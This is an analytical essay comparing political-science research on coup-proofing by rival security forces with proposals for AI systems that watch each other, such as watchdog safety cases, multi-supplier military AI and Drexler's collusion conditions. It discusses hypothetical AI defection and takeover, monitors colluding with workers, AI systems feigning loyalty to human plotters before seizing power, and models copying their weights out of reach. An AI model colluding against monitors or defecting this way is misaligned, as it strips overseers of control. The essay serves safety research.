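# Coup-proofing by rival security forces as a model for defending against AI defection

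## The proposal: AI systems that guard against each other, as rival armies do

Counterbalancing means protecting a government from its own army by keeping other armed forces outside the army's command, such as a presidential guard that answers only to the president or a militarized police force under the interior ministry. Several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed something similar for AI systems. People would run several different systems that watch each other, and would rely on the loyal ones to expose or stop any that turn against the people they work for. Political scientists have studied the military version for decades, so the AI proposal can be compared with a historical record. How useful that record is depends on the details of both arrangements.

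### Why rulers keep rival forces

A coup attempt is an illegal and open attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to seize executive power. This definition is essentially that of the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, and Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, explains why it needs to be narrow. Earlier datasets grouped coups with assassinations, revolutions, foreign invasions and even plane crashes. But insurgents and army officers pose different threats, and a defence against one may do nothing to stop the other.

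Between 1961 and 2005, rulers had good reason to fear their own officers. Powell used Archigos, a dataset on political leaders, to count how rulers lost office by irregular means in that period. Coups removed 210 of them, civil wars 28, popular uprisings 18, foreign interventions 16 and assassins 7. A ruler who fell irregularly was thus about thirteen times as likely to fall to insiders as to a foreign power. The count leaves out failed coups, and it cannot show whether any particular defence works.

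A ruler's usual tools do little to prevent coups. Repression may work against a restive public, but officers are armed and can fight back. Legal limits bind only an army that is willing to obey the law. Rulers have therefore turned to coup-proofing, which means anything they do to make a coup less likely to be attempted or to succeed. Powell sorts the methods by whether they reduce the army's willingness to attempt a coup or its ability to carry one out. Good pay, perks and new equipment reduce willingness, while ability depends on the army's size and organisation. The early United States shrank its army about as far as a state can. Within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War it had cut the Continental Army to 700 men, and it soon kept only some eighty privates to guard stores at two posts.

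Counterbalancing also works on ability, and it lets the ruler keep an army. The ruler sets up one or more counterweights, meaning armed forces outside the regular military's chain of command that can reach the places a coup must seize. (Researchers need rules for deciding which forces qualify, and the rules affect what they find.)

In Powell's account, plotters weigh the gains from a coup and its chance of success against the consequences of failure. Failure can mean prison, exile or execution, and the damage may spread well beyond the plotters. Powell's examples include the abolition of the whole military in Costa Rica and Haiti, a purge of one branch's officers in Kenya, and the massacre of ethnic groups associated with a coup in Liberia. A counterweight lowers the chance of success without changing what the plotters would gain.

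If that works, it can deter attempts, because would-be plotters expect to fail or to lose too much, or it can defeat the attempts that are made. A force could do either without the other. For example, a guard regiment that nobody knew about would deter no one but might still defeat a coup.

### The worry about AI, and one reply

An AI system defects when it turns against the people it works for by trying to take power or resources from them.

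Suppose that a company's AI agents write most of its software, move its money and schedule its deliveries, and that copies of the same model do this work in thousands of other companies. If the model began to act against its users, it would already have the passwords and permissions, so it would not have to break in. Its users would also depend on it for the systems they needed to respond. The model would be in the same position as an army garrisoned in the capital, and armies in that position overthrew most of the rulers in Powell's count.

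One reply is that the defenders' AI systems are just as embedded. A second model, from another developer, audits the same accounts and reviews the same code in the same companies, so it can reach whatever the first can reach. Its position is like that of a presidential guard stationed in the capital alongside the army units it guards against.

This reply is fair, but it addresses only position. An officer of the guard may be in the right place and still fail to notice the plot, notice it and wait to see who wins, or be part of it. The second model could fail in the same ways. Two systems that learned from much the same data might also go wrong in the same way at the same time, a risk with no close military parallel.

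The proposals for AI systems to watch each other also address two different dangers. One is that AI systems defect without human direction. The other is that people use AI systems to seize power, which would be an ordinary coup with machines in place of soldiers. A safeguard against the first danger may be useless against the second.

### Watchdogs and workers

The proposal closest to the research on coups concerns AI systems that defect by themselves. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer might argue that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting. Several industries already write such arguments, called safety cases. The "Coup-proofing" section of an appendix to the report cites research on coups for the analogy.

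It belongs to a family that Clymer and colleagues call incentive arguments. These concede that an AI system could do great harm and might even prefer to, and they claim that the risk of being caught will dissuade it, much as speeding fines dissuade drivers who would like to go faster. Talk of preferences here is only a way of describing behaviour: the system acts roughly as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function U. On that assumption it will behave acceptably if

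U(default) > U(unacceptable) × [1 − P(caught)] + U(caught) × P(caught)

The left side is the value the system places on never making an attempt. The right side is the value it can expect from its best attempt, which is the value of success times the probability of not being caught, plus the value of being caught times the probability of being caught, P(caught). Developers can therefore discourage attempts by making good behaviour more rewarding, success less rewarding, capture worse for the system, or capture more likely. Using AI systems to raise P(caught) for other AI systems is called coup-proofing. A soldier plotting a coup faces the same trade-off in Powell's account.

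How reliable the watchdogs must be depends heavily on the AI system's goals. Clymer and colleagues give an example of a system whose only goal is to maximise its next score, between 0 and 1. The developers give it 0.9 by default, between 0.9 and 1 for completing its task, and 0 if they catch it in an attempt to misbehave. Misbehaviour can then gain it at most a tenth of a point and is worthwhile only if the chance of capture is below 10 percent, so fairly poor watchdogs would be enough. But if ordinary service were worth a hundredth as much to the system as a successful takeover, and capture were again worth nothing, the same calculation shows that the watchdogs would have to catch it more than 99 times in 100. Clymer and colleagues accept that some AI systems might have aims so large that no practicable chance of capture would dissuade them.

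They describe an "AI police force" in which some AI systems, the workers, do the tasks, and others, the watchdogs, look for attempts by workers or fellow watchdogs to bring about unacceptable outcomes. A watchdog earns a reward for convincingly demonstrating such an attempt and a penalty for an invalid or unjustified report. Without the penalty, a watchdog could gain by accusing everyone.

Clymer and colleagues require that the AI systems have incentives developers can model, and that developers can predict whether the systems will coordinate to cause bad outcomes under the chosen set-up. They acknowledge that human evaluators may fail to verify the watchdogs' accusations reliably, and that watchdogs and workers may coordinate to obtain higher rewards. To address coordination, they suggest training the systems so that their goals are probably uncorrelated, and designing the set-up so that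 many systems would have to cooperate before anything terrible could happen. They offer no matching remedy for verification, which looks at least as serious a problem, because a watchdog that correctly accuses a worker gains nothing and protects nobody if the humans cannot tell that it is right.

They rate the argument's practicality as strong, since developers could make a reasonably good version without major research advances. They rate its maximum strength, meaning how much confidence it could ever give an evaluator, as moderate, because it depends on modelling the systems' motives correctly. They also rate its scalability, or how well it holds for very powerful AI, as moderate, because strongly superhuman systems might evade the incentives altogether. Every incentive argument also requires the AI systems' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to be secure. Otherwise, a system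 might copy itself out of its developers' reach.

The term "coup-proofing" is misleading in one respect, because a presidential guard can fight, while Clymer's watchdogs produce evidence that somebody else has to act on. Their nearest military counterpart is perhaps the informer in the officers' mess. An AI counterweight in the wider sense, a deployment meant to detect, report or block defection by other AI deployments, might also be able to revoke a rival's access or halt its transactions. That would make it more like a guard regiment, but it would also give another AI system the power to shut things down.

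### Several suppliers, against human plotters

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar focus mainly on people who use AI to seize power. They start from the fact that even dictators have needed other people, and soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders. An AI workforce could remove this risk for a plotter in three ways: leaders could make it openly loyal to themselves, someone could build it with secret loyalties, or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. In the first two cases, the danger comes from AI systems reliably obeying the wrong person.

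Among many other safeguards, they want governments to buy military AI from more than one provider. Under what they call "balance of production", no single provider should supply so many autonomous military systems that it could stage a coup by subverting its own products. They add that having several manufacturers is not enough, because if all of them rely on AI systems from one developer, that developer might subvert everything they make. They therefore want several independent AI projects to supply the systems that design and pilot the weapons. They also argue against merging AI development into one national project. One reason is that several projects of similar capability could deploy systems that monitor each other in high-stakes settings, which would be impossible if a single project had a large lead.

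It is less clear how small each provider's share would have to be. Forethought itself points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A provider with a quarter of the army's machines would therefore have enough for a coup, unless the other three quarters moved against it. Splitting the supply makes that resistance possible but does not guarantee it.

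The same work also describes dividing control of autonomous weapons among several people, which is different from dividing their supply among developers. Different weapons could report to different officers, or large groups of them could require approval from several people before acting. Two drone fleets from unconnected developers, both under one general, offer some protection against a developer who has built in a secret loyalty, but none against the general. If one developer supplies all the drones and two generals command them, there is some protection against either general but none against the developer. Against AI systems that defect by themselves, differences between the systems matter much more than the number of generals.

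The two dangers can also occur together. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe plotters who use AI systems that are only pretending to be on their side. Such a coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power from the plotters.

These writers have had some contact with scholars of coups. Forethought thanks both Joshua Clymer, who is listed first on the safety-case report, and Erica De Bruin, who wrote a book on counterbalancing, in its acknowledgements.

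### Collusion and competition

Any proposal to have AI systems guard against each other faces the objection that they will collude. K. Eric Drexler addressed this objection in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and returned to it in a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He thinks that collusion depends on conditions that designers control, and that people have wrongly treated it as inevitable.

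| | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | few | many |
| Effect of a holdout | a partial plot still works | one holdout ruins the plot |
| Histories and aims | similar | different, or opposed |
| Communication | free between any pair | a few limited channels |
| Decisions | repeated, with visible actions | single, with little visibility |
| Knowledge of these circumstances | common to all | not shared |

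He argues that a sensible engineer would choose most of the right-hand column anyway, because several competing systems give better answers than one and a varied set of critics catches more errors. His argument also depends heavily on the critics. If any one of them can expose a deceptive answer, a conspiracy has to include them all. The arrangement as a whole could then be trustworthy even when nobody has reason to trust any single part.

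The argument is a good one for systems that answer questions, which is the case Drexler had in mind, but it is weaker for AI agents spread through an economy. Such agents may work in the same place for months, exchange messages with other agents and see what the others do, which puts them in the left-hand column for both communication and repeated decisions. In his essay, Drexler prefers a design in which AI systems propose and criticize plans, humans choose, and specialized agents carry out limited tasks under separate oversight. His confidence about collusion applies to that design and does not automatically extend to whatever companies deploy.

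Differences in aims may also provide less protection than they seem to. Two AI systems with unrelated goals could each do better by removing human control and dividing what they gain than by exposing one another, just as two officers who dislike each other can join the same plot. This is also a problem for Clymer and colleagues' hope that uncorrelated goals will discourage collusion.

David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, draws a similar idea from political history. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin 2023), he complains that nearly everyone pictures AI as a corporate slave, a spreading blob or a single all-powerful machine, and he proposes separate AI individuals whom others can hold responsible. He calls the general remedy reciprocal accountability, in which rivals expose each other's abuses, as they do in markets, science and courts. Brin (2024) suggests offering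 AI systems electricity and memory space in return for taking on distinct identities, demanding identification before doing business with them, and then setting them against each other on our behalf, as people already do with lawyers.

Brin's (2026) comparison with lawyers shows where his model differs from the military one. Opposing lawyers argue before a judge who can enforce a ruling on both. In the middle of a coup there may be no such judge, because the dispute is over who will be obeyed. The watchdog scheme keeps human evaluators as the judge, so it depends on their still being in charge when the report arrives. Brin expects AI systems to understand easily the idea of dividing into independent units, but he thinks the hard part might be keeping the units separate enough to compete sincerely.

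### The argument in four premises

These writers differ on the danger and the remedy, but their proposals can be combined into a common argument for AI counterweights, which has four premises.

1. *Rival forces deter defection.* Those who might turn see the counterweight, expect to fail or to pay too much, and do not try. For AI systems this requires motives that a threat can influence, as in the inequality above.
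2. *If rival forces do not deter defection, they defeat it.* This asks nothing of the defector's motives. It asks that the counterweight notice in time, take the right side and be strong enough to matter.
3. *AI deployments can serve as rival forces in the relevant sense.* They have to be able to reach the same places as the systems they guard against, stay outside those systems' control, and avoid correlated failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a cause such as common training data.
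4. *The loss of effectiveness is bearable.* A ruler who divides his forces may have a weaker army when a foreign enemy arrives. A developer who runs several AI systems where one would do, limits what they can tell each other and has people check their accusations will also get less work out of them.

The first two premises can partly substitute for each other. If rival forces deterred every coup attempt, they would never need to defeat one. If they defeated every attempt, some attempts might be tolerable, depending on how much damage a failed attempt does. The third and fourth premises have no such substitute. Even if rival forces stopped every military coup, that would not help an AI developer whose watchdog systems fail together with the systems they watch, or who switches the watchdogs off because a competitor without them is moving faster.

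## What counts as a counterweight, and how it is measured

Findings on whether rival forces deter or defeat coups depend partly on what the researcher counts as a rival force. Much of the later work builds on a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria by James Quinlivan, an analyst at the American research institute RAND.

Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, set out to explain why the defeated Iraqi army never overthrew Saddam Hussein after the 1991 Gulf War, although many observers expected it to. Plotters had attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. But Hafez al-Asad, who took power in Syria in 1970, and Saddam, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were both still ruling when Quinlivan wrote.

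He found that all three governments did the same five things. They gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of the ruler's sect. They built a parallel military alongside the regular one. They ran several security agencies, which watched the army and each other. They trained their regular officers well, and they funded all of this.

### Holding the capital

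The parallel military helps a ruler whose own community is too small to fill the regular army and security forces. Asad belonged to the Alawites, a religious minority that made up 12 percent of Syrians. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 joined the security forces, there would be 13.7 of them for every 1,000 Syrians. Keeping order during an internal conflict can take as many as 20 per 1,000, as it did in Northern Ireland. Armies need even more people. A community needs more than 70,000 members to supply 10,000 soldiers of that age, roughly the lower ranks of one division, even if every eligible man serves.

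A ruler can therefore fill a guard, but not a national army, with people he trusts. If the guard is good enough, he can recruit the army from everyone else.

A parallel force can be much smaller than the army because in a coup a small group quickly seizes the centre of government and the rest of the state accepts the result. The force only has to be able to fight whatever disloyal units appear near a few critical places, most of them in the capital, rather than win a civil war against the whole army. Quinlivan adds that it should have the same kinds of weapons as the army, so that army officers take it seriously, and that it should report to the ruler through a channel other than the defence ministry. It must also believe that it can face regular units.

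Saudi Arabia's parallel army, the National Guard, is older than its regular one. In 1929 the Ikhwan, religious warriors who had fought for the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, revolted against him, and the guard grew out of the tribal forces that stood by him. It still recruits from the same tribes, while the regular army draws heavily on the Hejaz, which Ibn Saud conquered. In the 1970s the government decided to station the army in new military cities near the borders. It put National Guard garrisons in Jeddah, Riyadh and Ha'il, between the army and the capital, and sent other guard units to protect the oil installations in the east. By the late 1990s the guard had eight brigades and the army nine.

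Iraq had two parallel forces with different jobs. The Popular Army, the militia of the ruling Baath Party, was meant as a mass alternative to the regular army. It may have reached 650,000 members during the war with Iran, but it was lightly armed and poorly trained, and it mostly guarded rear areas and quiet parts of the front. The Republican Guard was the real defence against a coup. In 1980 it was a single large brigade, which Saddam had filled with party members and, increasingly, with men from his home town of Tikrit. Even when he sent the brigade to fight in Iran that autumn, one unit returned to Baghdad to protect the government.

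The Republican Guard later grew to 28 brigades because Saddam needed it at the front, and it could no longer recruit only from his inner circle. After the Gulf War he formed a Special Republican Guard, whose duties included protecting the government from the ordinary Republican Guard.

In Syria, Asad gave his brother Rifaat command of the Defense Companies, which guarded airfields and government buildings in and around Damascus. Asad fell ill in late 1983 and began to suspect that Rifaat meant to replace him. Rifaat's four brigades were the largest force in the city. In February 1984 two other parallel forces, the Special Forces and the Republican Guard, deployed in Damascus on Asad's side, and a standoff of about a month followed. Alawite sheikhs reportedly ordered their followers to quit the Defense Companies. Rifaat backed down after the brothers met face to face.

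The episode fits well with Quinlivan's claim about the capital. Asad's units only had to prevent a quick takeover, not destroy Rifaat's units, and the delay gave other pressures time to work.

### Agencies, training and money

Quinlivan points out that an army endangers a ruler when it acts, but a security agency can also endanger him by doing nothing. His answer is to make several agencies with overlapping duties compete, like sellers with one demanding customer. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the Iraqi government's only security chief, came close to overthrowing it, despite poor organisation and little political support. Iraq created more agencies after that. One of them, the Military Security Service, had 5,000 people, enough to place agents in every formation of the army.

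Quinlivan argues that training regular officers helps prevent coups because it makes them more cautious, even though it also makes them better at fighting. A skilled officer assumes that he may have to fight the parallel force, and he wants several times its strength before he attempts a coup. He therefore has to recruit more units and conspirators. They have to exchange more messages, and each message gives the security agencies another chance to discover the plot. Quinlivan offers no example of a plot that failed this way.

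Oil paid for most of this in Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Syria had less money, so it rewarded key supporters with import licences and let security officials profit from smuggling.

Quinlivan treats the survival of three governments as the essential demonstration that coup-proofing works, but his study has no comparison group of governments that took the same steps and fell. He also mentions other reasons why coups had become less popular by 1980, such as the failure of military governments to solve their countries' problems and officers' loss of prestige through defeat in war. And because all three governments used all five methods, we cannot tell from their survival what the parallel armies contributed. Measuring that contribution requires comparisons across many countries, and those require a definition of what counts as a parallel army.

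### What counterbalancing includes

A force counts as a counterweight if it is armed, commanded separately from the regular military, and able to reach the capital. The government's reason for creating it does not matter, so a militarized police force set up to fight bandits becomes a potential counterweight once it has barracks in the capital.

Some researchers use broader terms. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, examine the division of a country's military into rival organisations. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) equates counterbalancing with fragmenting a ruler's coercive apparatus. Under either description, a ruler who splits his army into two corps under one general staff might count as counterbalancing.

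The political scientist Erica De Bruin counts a force as a counterweight only if it is outside the regular military's chain of command. In a passage from her 2020 book, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, she explains that such forces develop organisational interests of their own over time. Two corps that answer to the same chief of staff have less reason to develop separate interests. Her definition also fits the AI proposals better, because an AI system is of little use as a guard if the system it watches can give it orders.

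Other kinds of coup-proofing can look similar.

An intelligence agency without troops can report that tanks are moving but cannot stop them. The AI watchdogs that Clymer and colleagues propose also monitor without using force, so findings about armed counterweights apply to them less directly.

A purge removes officers the ruler distrusts. Rotation moves officers to new posts before they can build a personal following. Both may disrupt a plot, but they don't create a separate force that could fight the army.

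*Ethnic recruitment* concerns who serves in a force, while counterbalancing concerns whom the force answers to, and researchers can measure the two separately. For example, *The Security-Force Ethnicity (SFE) Project* codes how much different ethnic groups participated in the officer corps and the ranks of Middle Eastern militaries between 1946 and 2013.

A ruler can try to buy the army's loyalty by giving it more money. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* calls this spoiling the military, and warns that the extra resources should also make a coup more likely to succeed if the army attempts one. For that reason, Jin's *Coup-proofing* (2024) counts cuts in military spending as coup-proofing. A larger army budget therefore counts as more coup-proofing for Powell and less for Jin.

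One force can combine several of these methods. The Saudi National Guard is a counterweight, but it also recruits from chosen tribes and channels subsidies to them. A researcher who records only that the guard exists may credit its separate command with an effect that came from kinship or money.

### Three hard cases

The first two conditions, arms and separate command, are not always easy to apply, for example to a secret police force without heavy weapons. Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, say the literature has no conclusive definition of secret police. They define them as internal security agencies that use violent policing and intelligence operations against opponents. De Bruin includes secret police among counterweights. Quinlivan treats them separately from the parallel military, and he doubts that even paramilitary police have balanced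 any army that has heavy weapons.

I would not settle this by the name of the agency.

Whether a security agency counts as a counterweight depends on which armed units it has and where they are. An office of analysts and informers is surveillance, not a counterweight, however much people fear it. A police agency with a few hundred riflemen in the capital is a weak counterweight, because it could arrest plotters or hold a radio station but could not stop a tank battalion. Some of Iraq's larger security agencies had uniformed units with heavier weapons, and those units would count.

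A presidential guard that reports to the army staff does not count as a counterweight, even if it is well armed and lives in the palace grounds, because a chief of staff who leads a plot also commands the guard. This rule excludes some forces that rulers have relied on. Quinlivan's list of parallel forces includes the Saudi Royal Guard regiment, which belonged to the army. Syria's 3rd Armoured Division was also part of the regular army, but it was stationed near Damascus under leaders with close ties to Asad and was known as the "anti-coup" division. Parts of it supported him against Rifaat in 1984. A researcher could try to code whom each commander would really obey, but few people outside the palace, and perhaps few inside it, would know.

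A rural militia has weapons and its own commanders, but it lacks reach if it needs several days to get to the capital, because the coup may be over by then. It might still help reverse the coup. The Saudi government traditionally placed National Guard bases in tribal areas so that the guard could retake cities that an enemy had captured. But retaking a capital is a much larger task than holding it, and a militia that can only retake it is not a counterweight in the sense used here.

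### Measuring shares of personnel

One way to measure rival forces across many countries is to ask how evenly each state divides its troops. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, use an "effective number" of ground forces:

effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first force's share of total personnel, s₂ is the second force's share, and so on. Political scientists use the same formula to count parties without giving a tiny party as much weight as a large one.

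If a country has an army of 100,000 and two other forces of 50,000 each, their shares of the total are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The squares of these shares add up to 0.375 (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625), and 1 divided by 0.375 is about 2.7. Three forces of equal size would give a score of exactly 3, and an army with no rivals would give a score of 1.

The measure reflects differences in size, which a simple count would miss. But squaring the shares gives small forces almost no weight, and Quinlivan argues that a small force in the right place can be enough to stop a coup. A state with an army of 300,000, a party militia of 300,000 and a palace guard of 5,000 would have an effective number of 2.03. Without the guard it would be 2.00, and without the militia 1.03. If the militia resembled Iraq's Popular Army, it would be less likely than the guard to stop a coup, yet it would add nearly all of the score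 above the 1.00 an army alone would get.

The personnel figures come from *The Military Balance*, an annual survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Jin notes that scholars have questioned the figures' consistency and accuracy, and that measures of this kind have included regular forces such as marines.

### Measuring command and location

*Mapping Coercive Institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) introduced the State Security Forces dataset, which covers 375 security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. It describes each force's command, staffing, equipment and deployment, and counts the security forces and potential counterweights in each state. De Bruin wanted to correct earlier data that used inconsistent rules for inclusion and covered too few years and places. Her first wave of research, on 65 countries, drew on more than 1,200 sources.

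In Jin's account of the coding, a military counterweight must be outside the regular military's chain of command and within 60 miles of the capital. The distance is somewhat arbitrary, since a mobile brigade 70 miles away might arrive before a badly equipped one at 50. But the rule keeps researchers from counting every police force with rifles as a defence against coups. Counting them all would be a serious error, because Political Violence at Glance's *Trends in Militarized Policing* (2020) reports that more than 75 percent of countries used some form of militarized policing in 2010.

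The two approaches can rank the same countries in opposite orders, as these invented examples show.

| Forces | Effective number | Counterweights by command and location |
|---|---|---|
| Army of 200,000; presidential guard of 4,000 in the capital, under the president | 1.04 | 1 |
| Army of 100,000; marine corps of 100,000, both under the general staff | 2.00 | 0 |
| Army of 100,000; two interior ministry forces of 50,000, one in the capital and one on a distant border | 2.67 | 1 |

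The country with the marines is heavily counterbalanced when measured by effective number, and the country with the presidential guard is hardly counterbalanced at all. De Bruin's rule, which is based on command and location, gives the opposite result. Suppose the guard always defeated coups and the marines always joined them. A researcher using effective numbers might conclude that dividing the armed forces makes coups more likely to succeed, while one using De Bruin's rule would conclude that counterweights help defeat coups.

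De Bruin's count gives a guard of 500 the same weight as one of 20,000, but it is better suited than effective number to questions about timing. *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) finds that the odds of a coup attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new force. To find this, a researcher has to know when the force began, and a change in effective number could equally come from the army shrinking.

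The same difference matters for AI. Four developers that each supply a quarter of a government's AI systems have an effective number of 4, even if all four built their systems on the same base model.

### Combining the indicators

Jin takes a third approach and estimates the overall extent of coup-proofing in 76 countries between 1965 and 2005. The estimate combines sixteen yes-or-no indicators, including different kinds of security forces, civilians in cabinet posts, purges and cuts in military spending. Jin uses a statistical model that psychologists developed for tests, in which answers to individual questions reveal an ability that nobody can observe directly:

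probability that an indicator is present = e^(α(Θ + β)) ÷ (1 + e^(α(Θ + β)))

Θ is the extent of coup-proofing in a given country and year. β is higher for indicators that appear easily, and α is higher for those that more sharply separate strongly coup-proofed governments from weakly protected ones. The model estimates all three from the data, so Jin does not have to decide in advance how much each indicator counts.

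The results give some support to De Bruin's emphasis on command and location. Militarized police appear even where coup-proofing is weak. Military units with independent command, and counterweights near the capital, tend to appear only where coup-proofing is strong, and they are the security-force indicators that best distinguish governments with more coup-proofing from those with less. But the combined score is less useful for judging rival forces. A ruler who purges his officers and one who builds a presidential guard could have similar scores, and if both survived, we could not tell from the score whether the guard had helped.

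The choice of measure has affected published results. According to Jin, Powell found no significant relationship between the effective number of ground forces and coup attempts, but found significantly fewer attempts where there were paramilitary forces. Both findings are about "counterbalancing" in the broad sense, and they do not necessarily conflict, because a country with a paramilitary force can still have an effective number close to 1.

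## Whether rival forces deter coup attempts

Deterrence is hard to observe because deterred coups leave no attempts to count. Belkin and Schofer illustrate this in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (2003) by comparing France and Syria. When they wrote, neither country had had a successful coup for more than thirty years. France's last was in 1958 and Syria's in 1970. Yet specialists would have agreed that the risk was much higher in Syria. France lacked the underlying causes of coups, while Syria had them but Asad kept them in check through patronage, ethnic recruitment and rival forces.

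Belkin and Schofer compare these underlying causes to cholesterol, which raises the long-term risk of a heart attack, and a sudden crisis to the jog that triggers one. They measure underlying risk by the strength of civil society, the government's legitimacy and the country's past coups. They expect governments with little underlying risk not to pursue coup-proofing.

If that is right, nearly all governments with heavy counterweights are in danger of a coup. A researcher who compared countries with and without counterweights would be comparing countries like Syria with countries like France, and might conclude that counterweights cause coups. To learn whether counterweights deter coup attempts, researchers have to compare rulers who had them with rulers who didn't but were in similar danger. They have tried to do this in different ways and have reached different answers.

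### Powell's evidence for deterrence

Powell doubts that motives explain much about where coups happen. Honduran president Manuel Zelaya was overthrown in 2009 after trying to abolish presidential term limits, and Mamadou Tandja of Niger was overthrown in 2010 after succeeding in abolishing them. But Nicaragua, Chad and Algeria also abolished term limits in those years, and Ecuador loosened its own, without their presidents being overthrown. Powell concludes that countries differ mainly in whether officers are able to organise a coup. Rival forces should make that harder, because plotters have to coordinate across organisations that distrust each other.

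*Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* tests this idea on global data for 1961 to 2000. Powell uses a selection model, which deals with an awkward feature of the data. We can see whether a coup would succeed only if somebody attempts it, and officers who expect to fail tend to stay in barracks. The attempts we observe are therefore not a random sample of possible coups. A model of this kind has two linked parts:

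an attempt occurs if Xβ + u > 0

an attempt that occurs succeeds if Zγ + v > 0

X and Z are measured characteristics of the country and its army, and β and γ are their estimated weights. The terms u and v cover unmeasured factors, such as the skill of the plotters, and the model allows them to be correlated. Deterrence concerns only the first line, where the weight on rival forces in β should be negative if they deter coups.

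Powell analyzed 4,695 observations, with controls including income, economic growth, political instability, the type of government, the size and funding of the army, and the time since the last coup. He concluded that counterbalancing and generous military funding both deter coup attempts, and that the army's characteristics matter far more than the economy. His dissertation extended the data to 2008 and again concluded that coup-proofing works.

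The detailed results appear weaker than this. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, summarise the findings of 42 earlier studies. By their coding, the estimated effect of the coup-proofing measure in Powell's article switches between positive and negative and is not consistently significant, even at the lenient 10 percent level. Military funding has no consistent effect either. The military variables that mattered in their coding were army size and military government. Larger armies went with fewer coup attempts, and military governments went with more.

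A likely reason for the mismatch is that Powell's significant result, according to Jin, was for paramilitary forces and not for the effective number. His case for deterrence by rival forces thus seems to rest on the paramilitaries. Gassebner and colleagues report that a study of 193 countries by Curtis Bell and Jun Koga Sudduth linked both paramilitary forces and a larger number of rival forces to fewer coup attempts between 1950 and 2011. Christian Houle's study of 128 countries found an association in the same direction, but it was not significant.

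### De Bruin's contrary result

Using her State Security Forces data, De Bruin finds in *Preventing Coups d'état* that rulers who counterbalance face no fewer coup attempts than those who don't. She also finds more attempts in the year after a ruler creates a new force. According to The Strategy Bridge, she finds this increase again in chapter 4 of her 2020 book, where it is statistically significant.

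In *6+1 Questions*, an interview about her book, De Bruin (2021) criticises many earlier studies for concentrating on rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power. This is a fair objection to Quinlivan's study, but it does not explain why she disagrees with Powell, whose sample is global and includes rulers who fell.

The studies' findings probably differ partly because they measure counterweights differently. Powell may count a paramilitary force stationed on a distant border, but De Bruin's location rule excludes it. A country with several such forces could look well protected in Powell's study and unprotected in De Bruin's.

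The two researchers also look at forces of different ages. Powell's result concerns whether paramilitary forces exist, and many of those forces may have been decades old. De Bruin's result about provocation concerns the year after a force is created. Both results could be correct, since officers might resent a new guard but decide, once it is established, that it is too strong to challenge. However, this would not explain why De Bruin finds no overall reduction in attempts from the counterweights that rulers already have.

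The general decline in coups might also explain why paramilitary forces appear to deter them. Belkin and Schofer cite about 357 attempts in the developing world between 1945 and 1985, or almost nine a year, but only 75 between 1986 and 2000, or five a year. If paramilitary forces became more common over the same decades for unrelated reasons, such as riots or the drug trade, a researcher who did not account for the decline would wrongly attribute it to them. The controls that Gassebner and colleagues list for Powell's article include the time since a country's last coup, but not the calendar year.

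Powell (2017) makes the disagreement harder to see by listing De Bruin's work alongside his own among studies showing that coup-proofing can "reduce the likelihood of coups". De Bruin finds that counterweights make an attempt more likely to fail, so this description fits her findings only if "coups" means successful coups rather than attempts.

### Whether more forces are better

Using data for 1975 to 1999, Böhmelt and Pilster find that coup attempts become less likely as a country moves from one force towards two of about equal strength, then more likely again as it divides its military further. They find this U-shaped pattern for attempts but not for whether attempts succeed. They therefore dispute an assumption behind both Powell's and De Bruin's questions, that if one rival force helps, more should help at least as much.

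Their explanation draws on theories of polarization and collective action. Two equal forces are as polarized as a military can be, since whichever moves first faces an opponent of its own size. With five equal forces, a plotter who controls one faces four others, but they have to agree on a response, and each might prefer to let another do the fighting. On this account, a ruler with an army and an equally strong national guard would do best not to add more forces.

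The U-shape's turning point is an effective number of about 2. That measure gives small forces almost no weight, so the U-shape is about how evenly troops are divided. A ruler could not safely use it to decide whether to have a small force such as a palace guard.

Reverse causation may also explain the rising half of the U. Rulers who fear a coup may keep adding forces, as Saddam did with his second Republican Guard. The countries with the most divided militaries would then include many that were already at the highest risk of a coup, even if the extra forces did not increase that risk.

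Gassebner and colleagues tested the effective number more demandingly with extreme bounds analysis, which tries a very large number of sets of control variables. Researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups and have never agreed on which to control for, so anyone looking for a significant result has many chances to find a set of controls that gives one. Gassebner and colleagues used monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, with 465 coup attempts, about half of them successful. Every regression included seven base variables for income, growth, democracy and past coups. To test another variable, they added it with every possible combination of up to three of the remaining candidates. They tested 66 variables in more than three million regressions.

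They then measured how consistently each variable's estimates fell on the same side of zero. A score of 1 means all the weight is on one side, and 0.5 means an even split. They required a score above 0.9. When they compared countries within regions, the effective number of forces scored 0.506, the lowest of all 66 variables. It was statistically significant in only about 1 percent of 32,564 regressions, which is less than expected by chance.

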